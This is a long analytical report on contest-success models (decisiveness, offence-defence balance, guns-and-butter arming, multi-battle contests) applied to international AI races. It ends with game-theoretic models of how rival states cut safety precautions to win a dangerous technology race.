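Records of who won can provide information that spending data doesn't. Both sides make equal effort in the equilibrium above, so if such contests happened many times, the share that A won would estimate φ. The records would contain no information about m, because neither side ever made more effort than the other.

Differences in stakes are more useful. Suppose A's stakes are 200 and B's are 100. The derivation still gives each side spending of mp(1 − p) times its own stakes, so A spends twice as much as B whatever m is. We can therefore infer the ratio of their stakes from the ratio of their spending, but how often A wins depends on m. If neither side has an advantage, A wins 66.7% of the time when m is 1 and 58.6% when it is 0.5.

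An accident that reduces one side's effort after it has made its plans would also provide evidence about decisiveness, because the rivals would then differ in effort for a reason unrelated to their stakes. Export controls on AI chips are weaker evidence, because a government usually chooses its targets partly by what it thinks they could win. They are weaker still if the target had time to respond by spending more on something else.

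### What "offence dominance" refers to

The phrase "offence dominance" is more confusing than "decisive" because scholars of war have used it for several different quantities. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the idea central to his field with a 1978 article, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, about how one state's efforts to make itself safer can make others less safe. Many scholars then added the balance between offence and defence to their main explanations of war, as James Fearon describes in a 1997 draft, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*.

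Jervis suggested two tests of whether attacking has the advantage. The first is whether a state needs to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attacking. The second is whether, with the forces it already has, a state does better to strike first or to wait for its rival to attack.

The second test corresponds to the first-strike advantage, f. Unlike φ, which belongs to a particular side, f goes to whichever side attacks first. Only one of two rivals can have a φ above one half, but both can gain by striking first. If A's φ is 0.7 and f is 0.1, A wins 80% of the time when it attacks first and 60% when B does. How this affects the decision to attack depends on the conditions that govern the choice between war and settlement.

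The first test is more complicated, because it depends on both φ and m. Suppose an attacker wins a quarter of the time when its effort equals the defender's. To get an even chance, it needs three times the defender's effort if m is 1, because its odds start at 1 to 3 and rise in proportion to its effort. If m is 2, it needs only 1.73 times the defender's effort, and if m is 4, only 1.32 times. In general, an attacker with a chance φ at equal effort needs

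$$\gamma = \left(\frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\right)^{1/m}$$

times the defender's effort to have an even chance of winning. Someone who measured offence dominance in dollars would report that offence had become much easier as m rose from 1 to 4, even though the attacker's chance at equal effort had stayed at a quarter. Jervis's first test therefore can't be translated into φ without a value for m.

*Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) uses such a multiple, γ, in its model. An attacking group of countries wins if its military strength is more than γ times the defenders'. A γ above one favours defenders, and one below favours attackers. The multiple can differ between pairs of opponents, for example because of sea access or nuclear weapons. Chance plays no part in the model, so it amounts to a contest with an infinite m, in which only γ can favour either side. The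 paper acknowledges that one could use a contest success function instead to allow for chance.

Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim's 1995 model has a parameter closer to φ. Each side can build weapons for attack and fortifications for defence, and the parameter determines how effective the weapons are against the fortifications. When m is 1 and spending on the two is equal, the parameter equals the attacker's odds. If weapons are half as effective as fortifications, the attacker's odds are 1 to 2, so φ is one-third.

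Grossman had separated attack from defence in another way in a 1991 model of peasants rebelling against a ruler. According to Caruso, in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, that model gives the time peasants spend on insurrection a different exponent from the time soldiers spend suppressing it. In effect, each side has its own m, so the balance depends on how much effort the two sides make in total, which a single m rules out. If the exponent is 0.5 for insurrection and 0.75 for soldiering, and each takes up 1% of the available time, the rebels have a 76% chance of winning. If each takes up 40%, their chance falls to 55.7%, so an equal increase in effort helps the defenders.

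*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance changes as both sides invest more in a conflict. (This is Ben Garfinkel, not the Michelle Garfinkel who wrote with Skaperdas.) In its simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on software flaws, further investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

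Imagine a software program with ten flaws. An attacker and a defender each search for them, and each has the same probability, q, of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker succeeds if it finds at least one that the defender has missed. Its chance of success depends on q, even though the two sides are always equally good at finding flaws. If q is 1%, the attacker succeeds 9.5% of the time, because it rarely finds anything. If q is 50%, it succeeds 94.4% of the time. If q is 99%, it again succeeds 9.5% of the time, because the defender has repaired nearly everything.

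No single value of φ, m or f describes this pattern. With a common exponent, the ratio form depends only on the two sides' relative effort, so a modeller would have to let φ vary with total effort. This seems especially important for AI that finds software flaws. A tool that makes searching easier for everyone could help attackers at first and defenders later, so evidence from the early period would be misleading about the later one. The example also assumes that the defender repairs flaws as soon as it finds them, which real organizations often fail to do.

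*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, Bressler and Dafoe, 2024) connects offensive advantage to the cost of arming. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and then decide whether to attack. A strong defensive advantage is best for both, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. An intermediate offensive advantage is worst, because deterrence requires heavy arming. A strong offensive advantage falls between the two, because war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less costly.

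This resembles the result for φ, where spending is also highest between the extremes, but the reason is different. In the contest model, spending falls because one side is nearly certain to win and effort adds little. In Trager's model, the offensive advantage goes to whichever state attacks, and under strong defence the states arm little because neither needs many arms to be safe. Neither result therefore confirms the other, but both are evidence against the common assumption that every increase in the advantage of attacking leads to more arming.

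### The case for a single parameter

One argument against separating these quantities is that adding parameters nobody can measure may make a model look more precise than it is. Separating them is also unnecessary if the only question is how much two evenly matched rivals will spend, because their spending depends only on the product of m and V.

That number also matters for more than spending. Suppose both sides have chosen their efforts and an accident then destroys a fifth of B's computing power. If m is 2 and V is 100, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 61%, which is worth 11.0 to A. If m is 1 and V is 200, A's chance rises to only 55.6%, but the gain is worth 11.1 because the prize is larger. A would pay almost the same to cause the accident in either case, and B would pay almost the same to prevent it. Someone studying incentives for sabotage might reasonably ignore the difference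 between the two contests.

We can't predict from the product alone whether the rivals will take part. Suppose entering the race costs each rival an extra 10, perhaps to build a first data centre. With m at 1 and V at 200, each would still net 40. With m at 2 and V at 100, each would lose 10, so at least one of them would do better to stay out. We also can't tell from the product who is likely to win after the accident, which is what matters to everyone outside the race.

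A better argument for a single parameter is that changes in technology often affect several quantities at once. Tanks and aircraft probably made a lead in forces count for more and made striking first more useful. If the two always moved together, a single index of military technology would lose little information.

Decisiveness and side advantage can also be linked mathematically. Hirshleifer remarked that each side's effort could be multiplied by a coefficient for its effectiveness, but left this out for simplicity. If each unit of A's effort is as effective as 1.5 of B's, the exponent m applies to this advantage as well as to any lead in effort. At equal effort, A's chance of winning is then 55.1% if m is 0.5, 60% if m is 1 and 69.2% if m is 2. When A's edge is described this way, changing m also changes φ.

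Because of this link, greater decisiveness does not always increase arming. With stakes of 100 and A's units 1.5 times as effective as its rival's, raising m from 0.5 to 1 increases each side's spending from 12.4 to 24.0. But if A's units are ten times as effective, the same rise in m reduces each side's spending from 9.1 to 8.3. A higher m makes the outcome more sensitive to each side's effort, but it also increases A's advantage, which in the second case becomes so large that neither side has much reason to spend more. A higher m therefore reliably increases arming only if the rivals are fairly evenly matched or φ stays fixed as m changes.

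A modeller who uses one parameter therefore has to know how the edge changes with it, and can find out only by separating the two quantities first.

### When a gamble is worth less than a share

A lottery and a division are equivalent only if the rivals are risk-neutral. People, companies and governments often aren't, especially when they could lose a lot. Garfinkel and Skaperdas list risk aversion among the reasons adversaries might prefer a settlement to a fight.

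Suppose A and B each start with wealth of 100 and compete for a prize of 100, with m = 1 and neither side having an advantage. Each values wealth by its logarithm, a standard way to represent risk aversion, so losing half its wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps. If they divide the prize in proportion to effort, there is no risk, and each tries to end up with as much wealth as possible. Each therefore spends 25, as a risk-neutral side would, and finishes with 125.

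If the winner takes the whole prize, each side spends about 22.4, leaving the winner with 177.6 and the loser with 77.6. Each spends less than when the prize is divided because a side pays the same for its effort whether it wins or loses, and a unit of wealth is worth more to it after a loss. The average outcome is 127.6, but each side values the gamble the same as a certain 117.4. Both would therefore prefer to divide the prize, even though they spend more when it is divided.

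Risk aversion also distorts estimates of decisiveness. An observer who knew that the stakes were 100, saw each side spend 22.4 and assumed that both were risk-neutral would calculate an m of 0.89, when the true value is 1. The error comes entirely from the rivals' attitude to risk.

How much this matters depends on the size of the prize compared with what the rivals already have. If each rival started with 1,000 instead of 100, it would spend 24.96 in the lottery, almost exactly the risk-neutral amount. It would value the gamble at about 1,023.8, slightly less than the 1,025 it would get from the division. The equivalence is probably good enough for a large company competing over one product, but it isn't for a state that thinks it would lose its independence if it lost an AI race.

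The equivalence can also fail for risk-neutral rivals if dividing the prize changes its total value. Suppose a company would earn 100 from an AI product if it had no competitors, but two companies sharing the market would push prices down and earn 40 each. Before subtracting what it spends, each company would then value an even chance of winning the whole market at 50 and an even split at only 40. If two states could each get most of a technology's benefits from limited access, sharing it might instead be worth more to them than an even chance of sole control. In both cases, chances of winning and shares of the prize are not interchangeable, so a value of m estimated from market shares may not apply to a race that only one side can win.

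## Working out how much rivals arm

Two equal rivals competing for a fixed prize each spend mV/4, so dissipation is m/2 and reaches 100% when m is 2. This result assumes that the prize stays the same size however much the rivals spend, and that either can stay out without losing anything. Neither assumption fits two AI powers especially well. A state that funds a race from its own economy leaves less to compete over, and staying out may not protect what it has. Economists use another model for that situation, called guns and butter, in which decisiveness affects arming differently.

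### Fixed prizes and the threshold at m = 2

If m is 3, each side spends 75 under the formula for an even chance of winning 100, so each loses 25 on average. Either side would do better to spend nothing. If B spends nothing, however, A can win by spending a tiny amount. B would then do better to spend slightly more than A, and the two would bid each other up again. When m is above 2, there is no symmetric equilibrium in which each side spends a fixed amount.

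Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) showed in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* that an equilibrium still exists if the rivals randomise, each choosing its effort by chance from a range of amounts. This can describe a government that doesn't choose its spending at random, as long as its rival can't predict what it will spend.

In one of their examples, m is 3, the prize is 3 and the sides spend in whole units. In equilibrium, each side spends 0 with probability 1/7, 1 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 3/7. Against a rival that does this, all three amounts give the same average payoff of 3/14, so neither side can gain by favouring one of them. Together they spend 2.57 on average, or 86% of the prize.

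Baye and colleagues proved that the rivals' combined spending never exceeds the value of the prize on average, whatever m is. They also found a lower limit for symmetric equilibria with m above 2. If the prize is worth 80 of the smallest units a side can spend, the rivals' combined spending averages at least 97.5% of the prize's value, and if they can spend any amount, it averages 100%. Raising m further above 2 therefore has no effect on what two equal rivals spend on average. An analyst predicting total spending in an AI race between them wouldn't need to know whether m was 3 or 10, although the difference would matter a lot for predicting who wins after one side gains a small lead.

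The two sides can still spend more in a particular contest than the prize is worth. In the example with a prize of 3, both sides spend 2 about 18% of the time, for a total of 4. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* defends Gordon Tullock's much-criticized claim about overspending on these grounds. In the limit of infinite m, with a prize of 100, each side is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 100, and their total exceeds 100 half the time. Two AI powers could therefore together spend more on a race than winning it was worth without either making a mistake.

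In laboratory experiments, dissipation rises with m, as the theory predicts, but by less. Baye and colleagues discuss a 1989 experiment in which Millner and Pratt had pairs of people compete for a prize of $8. Average dissipation was 56% when m was 1, where the theory predicts 50%, and 84% when m was 3, where it predicts at least 97.5%. Subjects could add to their spending over a short period, so the game differed slightly from the one in the theory. Baye and colleagues suspect that risk aversion explains the remaining gap at m = 3. That is plausible, but in the earlier example with logarithmic values, risk aversion reduced spending at m = 1, where these subjects spent more than the theory predicts.

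The prediction of full dissipation also requires both sides to choose without seeing the other's choice. Suppose m is 3, the stakes are 100, and A can visibly commit 53 before B decides. Any spending by B would then cost more than its expected winnings, so B spends nothing and A has a net gain of 47. Total spending is about half what it would be if they chose at the same time. A state might deter its rival this way by starting an enormous data centre that satellites can see, but only if the rival believes that the state can't cancel the project or rent it out for something else.

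### When the rivals fight over what they produce

In the guns-and-butter model, each side has resources R and divides them between arming and producing something useful. The winner takes everything that both sides have produced. If A arms with G_A and B with G_B, A's expected payoff is

$$p_A\,(2R - G_A - G_B)$$

One more unit of arming raises A's chance of winning but reduces output by one unit. A loses that unit only if it wins, because if it loses the contest it gets no output anyway. When both sides arm with the same amount G, an extra unit adds m/(4G) to A's chance of winning an output of 2(R − G), and costs it half a unit on average. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

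$$\frac{m}{4G}\cdot 2(R-G) = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G = \frac{m}{m+1}\,R$$

The table compares this with dissipation in the fixed-prize contest.

| Decisiveness (m) | Fixed prize: share of the stakes spent | Guns and butter: share of resources spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 100% on average | 80% |

The two columns are percentages of different things. If two states each have resources of 100 and m is 4, they together spend 160 on arming and compete for the remaining 40 units of output. Relative to this prize, they arm much more heavily than in any fixed-prize equilibrium.

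In *Anarchy*, a chapter on relations between parties with no authority above them, Skaperdas (2005) notes that a higher m always means more guns and less butter in this model. He suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War were a more decisive technology, with a higher m, than the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

Nothing special happens at m = 2 in the guns-and-butter model. In the fixed-prize contest, a side that expects to lose money can spend nothing and be no worse off. In guns and butter, a side that doesn't arm loses its own output as well, so it has no safe alternative to arming.

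Most rivalries are probably somewhere between the two. Suppose the winner takes only a share c of each side's output, and each side keeps the rest whatever happens. The same calculation has each side arm with

$$\frac{cm}{2 - c + cm}$$

of its resources. When m is 1 this is simply c/2, so states with half their output at risk would spend a quarter of their resources on arming, and states with a tenth at risk would spend 5%. The threshold also comes back, because a side can now stay out and keep what is safe. An equilibrium with fixed, equal efforts exists up to an m of 3 when half of output is at risk, but only up to about 2.1 when a tenth is.

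For two AI powers, the prediction therefore depends as much on the share of each economy the winner could take as on decisiveness. Someone who thinks that the winner will control everything the loser has, and that m is at least 1, should expect each state to put at least half of its resources into the race. No government spends close to that much on AI. This may be because governments think that much less is at risk, think that small leads matter less, or haven't yet started to treat AI as this kind of contest, but we can't tell which from current spending alone.

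Garfinkel and Skaperdas also show that rivals in this model arm just as much if war destroys part of the output, because the gain from another unit of arms and its cost shrink in the same proportion. Arming also stays the same if the rivals expect to avoid war by dividing the output according to their chances of winning. A peaceful settlement between AI powers could therefore leave them spending just as much on the race, and the continuing cost of arming can be a motive for war.

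### Poorer rivals and more productive ones

So far the two sides have had equal resources. In the guns-and-butter model, a richer state often arms no more than a poorer one. Both sides compete for the same total output, and each unit of arming reduces that total by the same amount, whichever side arms. Both therefore choose the same level of arming, m/(m+1) times the average of their resources.

Suppose A has resources of 100, B has 50, and m is 1. Each puts 37.5 into arms, which is 37.5% of A's resources and 75% of B's. Their chances of winning are equal, so on average they end up with the same amount, even though A started with twice as much. This is Hirshleifer's paradox of power. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, he distinguished a strong form, in which the poorer side catches up completely, from a weak form, in which it only narrows the gap.

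The strong form holds only if the poorer side can afford to match its rival. Its resources have to be more than m/(m+1) times the average, which works out as more than

$$\frac{m}{2+m}$$

of the richer side's resources. The poorer side needs more than a fifth of what its rival has when m is 0.5, a third when m is 1, half when m is 2 and two-thirds when m is 4. Below that limit, it spends everything on arming and still falls behind. With resources of 100 and 50, the results are:

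| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side arms with | Poorer side arms with | Richer side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 4 | 58.4 | 50 | 65% |
| 6 | 60.0 | 50 | 75% |

The richer side starts with 66.7% of the resources. At m = 4 it can expect 65% of the output, so the poorer side has still gained slightly. Hirshleifer expected the richer side to pull further ahead above a certain level of decisiveness, which in this example is an m of about 4.3.

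If two AI powers behaved like this, then for any m up to 2, a state with half its rival's resources could match it in the race by committing a much larger share of its own. Each side's total computing power would then be a poor guide to who was likely to win. But the relevant resources are those a state can turn into effort. Money doesn't help a state match its rival's computing power if nobody will sell it the chips.

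The paradox also depends on the rivals being risk-neutral and producing goods that are substitutes. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that if either assumption fails, a larger endowment generally gives a side a better chance of winning. Both could easily fail for states, which tend to fear catastrophic losses and produce different kinds of goods. The paradox is therefore probably a better reason to expect poorer states to put a larger share of their resources into arming than to expect them to catch up with richer ones.

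A side's higher productivity can benefit its rival more than itself. Suppose both sides have resources of 100 and m is 1, but each unit that A puts into useful production yields 2 units of output while B's yields 1. A gives up more output for each unit of arms, so it puts only 43.9 into arms while B puts in 62.1, and A wins 41.4% of the time. If A were only as productive as B, each side would expect 50 units of output. A's better technology raises its own expected output to 62.1 and B's to 87.9.

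Skaperdas illustrates this tendency with Central Asian peoples who were less productive than settled states but repeatedly conquered them. He warns against taking it literally, since productive states are sometimes also the more powerful ones. AI gives another reason for caution, because the calculation assumes that A's technology improves only its useful production, whereas better chips or training methods would probably also help it win the race. If they help equally with both, A simply has more resources, and the ordinary paradox of power applies. The result for productivity is more relevant to a state whose companies could earn a lot by using their computing power to serve customers, because they would give up that income by diverting it to the race.

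Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, tested the paradox in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 subjects, and the results supported it. This is evidence that people don't need to be able to solve the equations to behave this way. But each subject decided alone how to divide an endowment provided by the experimenter, whereas a government that wants to put three-quarters of its resources into a race has to take them from people who will object.

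### When one side cares much more about winning

In a fixed-prize contest, greater decisiveness can reduce arming when the rivals have very different stakes or when one side's effort is far more effective than the other's.

Suppose A's stakes are 500 and B's are 100. A always spends five times as much as B, so A's odds of winning are 5 to the power m.

| Decisiveness (m) | A spends | B spends | A's chance of winning |
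|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53.4 | 10.7 | 69.1% |
| 0.96 | 69.5 | 13.9 | 82.4% |
| 1.15 | 67.5 | 13.5 | 86.4% |
| Infinite | 50 on average | 10 on average | 90% |

Combined spending peaks at 83, when m is about 0.96. It falls only slightly at first, and the equilibrium in fixed efforts disappears when m reaches about 1.16, because B would then do better to spend nothing. When m is infinite, B spends nothing four times out of five, and A spends a random amount between 0 and 100, averaging 50. Their combined spending then averages 60.

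The greater the difference in stakes, the lower the value of m at which arming peaks. When one power's stakes are ten times the other's, the peak is at an m of about 0.67. The common claim that an AI race must intensify as small leads become more important therefore assumes that both powers care about winning by similar amounts. If one sees the race as a matter of survival and the other as a commercial opportunity, a more decisive contest might lead the less concerned power to give up and the other to relax.

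### Whether the rivals can go on coexisting

So far, this report has considered a single contest. Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* studies rivals that keep fighting over the same resources indefinitely. His examples include international struggles over the world's resources, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, and male elephant seals. He argues that anarchy lasts if decisiveness is low enough and incomes are high enough, and these conditions follow fairly directly from a simplified version of such a struggle.

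Suppose two sides hold 55% and 45% of the available resources, and each puts the same fraction of its holdings into fighting. The ratio form determines the share of resources that each side holds next, and each draws on that share for the next round of fighting. Each round raises the ratio of the two sides' holdings to the power m.

| Round | Stronger side's share, m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
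| Start | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 55% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 55% | 69.1% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 55% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 50.3% | 55% | 96.1% |

If m is below 1, any lead shrinks, and the two sides can coexist. If m is above 1, any lead grows until one side has nearly everything.

Coexistence can be very unequal even when m is below 1. If A devotes a 10% larger share of its resources to fighting than B does, the long-run ratio of A's holdings to B's is 1.1 to the power m/(1 − m). This ratio rises steeply as m approaches 1. A ends up with 1.1 times as much as B when m is 0.5, but 2.4 times as much when m is 0.9.

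This gives each side a strong reason to fight harder, which is why income matters too. If each side chooses how much to fight with the long-run division in mind, each puts m/(2 − m) of its resources into fighting in equilibrium. That share is a third when m is 0.5 and two-thirds when m is 0.8, and it approaches 100% as m approaches 1. If each side has 100 units of resources and needs an income of at least 40 to survive, anarchy breaks down once m exceeds 0.75, well below the level at which a lead would start to grow by itself.

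The threshold of 1 depends on the assumption that every resource is at stake in every round, which is probably too strong for AI powers. If half of each side's resources were permanently safe, an equal division would remain stable for any m up to 2. Two nuclear-armed states might be able to protect most of what they have from each other, in which case an AI race could be fairly decisive without a small lead growing into complete dominance. The threshold also applies to m measured by resources, not by progress in AI.

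*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* describes a simulation of repeated contests among 10,000 players on a grid, who can cooperate, exploit cooperators or fight their neighbours. It focuses mostly on values of m below 1 and finds that fighters and cooperators can coexist if players stake a large enough fraction of their resources on each fight. The players copy successful neighbours instead of anticipating what a rival will do, so the simulation is a weak guide to two governments that watch each other closely.

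### When victory takes several wins

An AI race might also be a series of contests, such as one for each generation of systems, with a single prize at the end. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much two rivals spend on such a series.

A best-of-three series with stakes of 100 and m = 1 in each battle shows the main effect. Each side spends 16.4 in the first battle. If A wins it, A needs one more victory, while B needs two and would have to spend heavily in a third battle. Winning the second battle is therefore worth 75 to A but only 25 to B, so A spends 14.1 and B spends 4.7. A then wins the second battle 75% of the time and the series 87.5% of the time.

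Economists call this the discouragement effect. The side that falls behind has little reason to keep trying, so the leader can win while spending little. The rivals spend an average of 64 across the whole series, more than the 50 they would spend on a single battle but well short of the full prize.

The example also shows that a series can look much more decisive than its battles are. The first battle is an even contest in which luck matters a great deal, yet its winner nearly always takes the prize. Someone who saw early leaders in AI usually stay ahead might conclude that m was high, when in fact they stayed ahead because their rivals had stopped trying.

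Deng and colleagues prove that this effect persists however long the series is, provided the order of wins and losses doesn't matter. In a tug-of-war, for example, a side wins by getting a set number of victories ahead. Even if that number is very large, total spending stays under a fixed limit that is less than the value of the prize, because a side that falls far enough behind gives up long before the end.

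They get a different result when a side has to win a certain number of battles in a row. A single loss wipes out the leader's progress, so the side that is behind always has a reason to keep competing. As the required number of consecutive wins grows, total spending approaches the full value of the prize. More generally, they show that spending approaches this level only if the leader remains motivated to finish and its rival keeps a substantial chance of overtaking it. These results cover ratio-form battles with m no higher than 1, so high decisiveness does not cause the heavy spending.

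How much two AI powers spend may depend partly on whether early success lasts. The power that falls behind may reduce its effort if data, customers and trained models carry over from one generation to the next, but both may keep spending heavily throughout the race if each new method makes the previous leader's advantages obsolete.

### When winning brings an advantage in the next contest

In a single contest, an advantage for one side reduces spending by both. Mehlum and Moene (2005), in *Fighting against the odds*, argue that an advantage can instead increase spending if the winner gains it for later contests, as a government does when it controls the army and police. The rivals are then competing for the advantage as well as the immediate prize.

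Suppose there is a contest every year for a prize of 100, m is 1, and last year's winner has a side advantage φ. Both sides value next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's. The next table compares what each side spends per year with what it would spend in a single contest with the same φ.

| Last winner's φ | Single contest | Contest every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 32.8 |
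| 0.8 | 16 | 34.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 32.1 |

When φ is 0.8, the chance to start next year with the advantage raises the stakes from 100 to 217. This increases arming by more than the unevenness of the contest reduces it. A permanent edge for one AI power should therefore reduce arming, while an edge that passes to the most recent winner could increase it. This contrast depends on the weaker side believing that it would get the advantage if it won.

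*Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) models the long-run outcome of repeated contests. Each player inherits a stock of power that wears away unless the player invests in it, and players with more power have a better chance of winning resources. Depending on the initial distribution, power ends up divided equally among all the players or only some of them, or held by just one. In large enough groups, it always ends up with a few.

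Papazyan uses the difference form, in which effort adds most to a player's chances when the rivals are closely matched. A player who is far behind therefore gains little by investing and tends to fall further back. In the guns-and-butter model, which uses the ratio form, poorer sides instead put a larger share of their resources into the contest. Whether a lagging AI power is expected to catch up or give up can therefore depend on the formula as well as the value chosen for decisiveness.

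His result for large groups doesn't automatically apply to two powers. With only two rivals, the difference form gives the leader and the laggard exactly the same benefit from one more unit of power. If k is 0.1 and A is 30 units ahead, another unit raises either side's chance of winning by about 0.45 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points if they were level. The gap reduces both sides' reason to invest equally, so it won't widen unless the leader can add to its power more easily than the laggard. An AI power might be able to do this if its systems speed up its own research. This advantage in producing effort could let the leader pull away even if decisiveness were low.

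## Working out how far rivals cut safety in a race

A state that wants to win a technology race can spend more or take more risks. If it skips safety tests, it may finish sooner, but it also raises the chance of an accident that harms everyone, including itself and its rival. Several models treat this as a contest in which each side gives up safety, instead of money, for a better chance of winning. Decisiveness affects how much safety the rivals give up in much the same way as it affects arms spending, but the amount also depends on what they know about each other.

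### Paying for speed with safety

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) analyzes two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as a new biological weapon or an advanced AI system. Each state starts with a research capability, x, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum μ. The race is assumed to be too short for the states to change their capabilities, so each chooses only its level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit, so a state with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.7 has a performance of 0.5.

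The difference form turns the gap in performance into each state's chance of winning. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for both states. A state gets 1 if it wins and the technology works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely. Here η is enmity, which runs from 0, when a state doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks its rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. If A wins with probability p, its average payoff is

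$$p\,s_A + (1-\eta)(1-p)\,s_B$$

Emery-Xu and colleagues write decisiveness as m, but it is the same parameter as k in the difference form, measured here per unit of safety. When k is 4, a state that abandons safety completely is favored by about 55 to 1 over an equally capable rival that takes every precaution. When k is 6, the odds are about 400 to 1.

Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this parameter as the predictability of research. They expect it to be low when building a technology means searching through many ideas for one that works, and high when the technology refines an existing one. This is close to the idea that decisiveness measures how little luck matters, but "predictable" could also mean that everyone is confident the technology is possible, or that each laboratory knows roughly when it will finish. Neither implies that the better performer nearly always wins, which is what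 a high k means in the formula. In a note, they add that the same parameter represents offensive advantage in models of war. That interpretation does not work when the formula gives a chance of winning outright.

### Two equal rivals

Suppose the two states are equally capable and both know it, with k at 4 and η at 0.9. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.1, for an average of 0.55. But if A cuts its safety to 0.83, its chance of winning rises to 66% and its average payoff to 0.58. B has the same reason to cut, and A then has a reason to cut further. They stop when both are at 0.56. Each still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is now 44%, and the average payoff for each has fallen to 0.31.

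The general result takes only a few steps. When both states have the same safety level s, a small cut in A's safety raises its chance of winning by k/4 times the size of the cut. Winning instead of losing is worth ηs to A, because it gets s on average if it wins and (1 − η)s if B does. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if A wins, which happens half the time, so it costs A half the size of the cut. The gain and the cost are equal when

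$$\frac{k\,\eta\,s}{4} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \min\left(1,\ \frac{2}{k\eta}\right)$$

Equal rivals therefore take no risks as long as kη is 2 or less. At k = 4 they remain safe up to an enmity of 0.5, but at k = 20 only up to 0.1. Even two somewhat unfriendly states could run a very dangerous race if small differences in performance nearly always decided it.

The formula depends only on the product of k and η, so a race with k = 4 and η = 0.9 has the same safety level, 0.56, as one with k = 8 and η = 0.45. Spending on arms likewise depended on the product of decisiveness and the stakes, and for a similar reason. If the technology works whoever wins, the stakes are 1 − (1 − η) = η. Enmity is therefore partly a measure of prize concentration. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that it can be high because two states are bitter rivals or because the technology would make the winner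 much more powerful. They expect little corner-cutting in a race for a slightly better fighter jet, even between bitter rivals.

As with arming, an observer can't tell from the choices of two equal rivals whether decisiveness or enmity is high, but would learn more from the choices of unequal rivals. If one state's capability is 0.3 higher than the other's, and both know it, the risk of disaster is 40% in the race with k = 4 and η = 0.9 and 27% in the race with k = 8 and η = 0.45. The more capable state wins 60% of the time in the first race and 72% in the second.

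So far, only the winner's precautions have affected the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example because both states run dangerous tests. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because part of the benefit of its precautions goes to its rival. If the rivals are equal and their precautions count equally, safety in the example with k = 4 and η = 0.9 falls from 0.56 to 0.31. This version is probably closer to an AI race, since a laboratory can have a serious accident without finishing first.

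They also let some states mind a disaster less than others. They suggest that autocracies might mind less than democracies, and find that a democracy takes more risks against such a rival than against another democracy. Any state that worries less about accidents would have the same effect on its rival, whether or not it is an autocracy.

### When better performance always wins

The model generalizes an earlier one by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses the same kind of capabilities, safety levels and enmity, but the team with the best performance always wins. The later model approaches this case as k grows without bound.

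Suppose η is 0.9, A's capability is 0.3 higher than B's, and both know this. To overtake A, B would have to choose a safety level more than 0.3 below A's. If A chose complete safety, B could win with a safety level of just under 0.7, which is much better for B than the 0.1 it would get from A's safe victory. A therefore has to cut its own safety until B no longer gains by overtaking it, which happens at 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. B would then have to go below 0.03 to win, and its payoff would be no better than if it let A win. In the later model's limit, A chooses 0.33 and B chooses 0.03 in equilibrium.

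A is certain to win this race, but the chance of disaster is still 67%. If A's lead were 0.9 or more, it could be completely safe and still win. If there were no lead, neither state would take any precautions, and disaster would be certain.

The next table adds two finite values of k. It shows the risk of disaster when η is 0.9 and both states know the gap between their capabilities.

| Gap in capability | k = 4 | k = 8 | k infinite |
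|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% | 72.2% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 40.0% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| 1.0 | 10.1% | 9.5% | 0% |

Greater decisiveness makes a close race much more dangerous, but it can make a lopsided one safer. When the gap is 1.0, the leader takes every precaution in all three cases, so the only danger is the small chance that a careless laggard wins, which disappears when k is infinite.

### What the rivals know about each other

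Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three settings. In the first, no state knows any state's capability, including its own. In the second, each state knows only its own, and in the third, both capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that the first setting was close to the position of AI researchers, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

When capabilities are unknown or private, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the risk of disaster, unless it is zero, always rises with decisiveness. For public capabilities, they prove only that the risk is higher as k approaches infinity than as k approaches zero. The table suggests why a stronger proof would be difficult, since the overall risk averages close races, in which decisiveness raises the risk, with lopsided ones, in which it may not. In their simulations with plausible parameter values,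 the risk under public information rises sharply with k at first, then falls slightly once k is above about 20.

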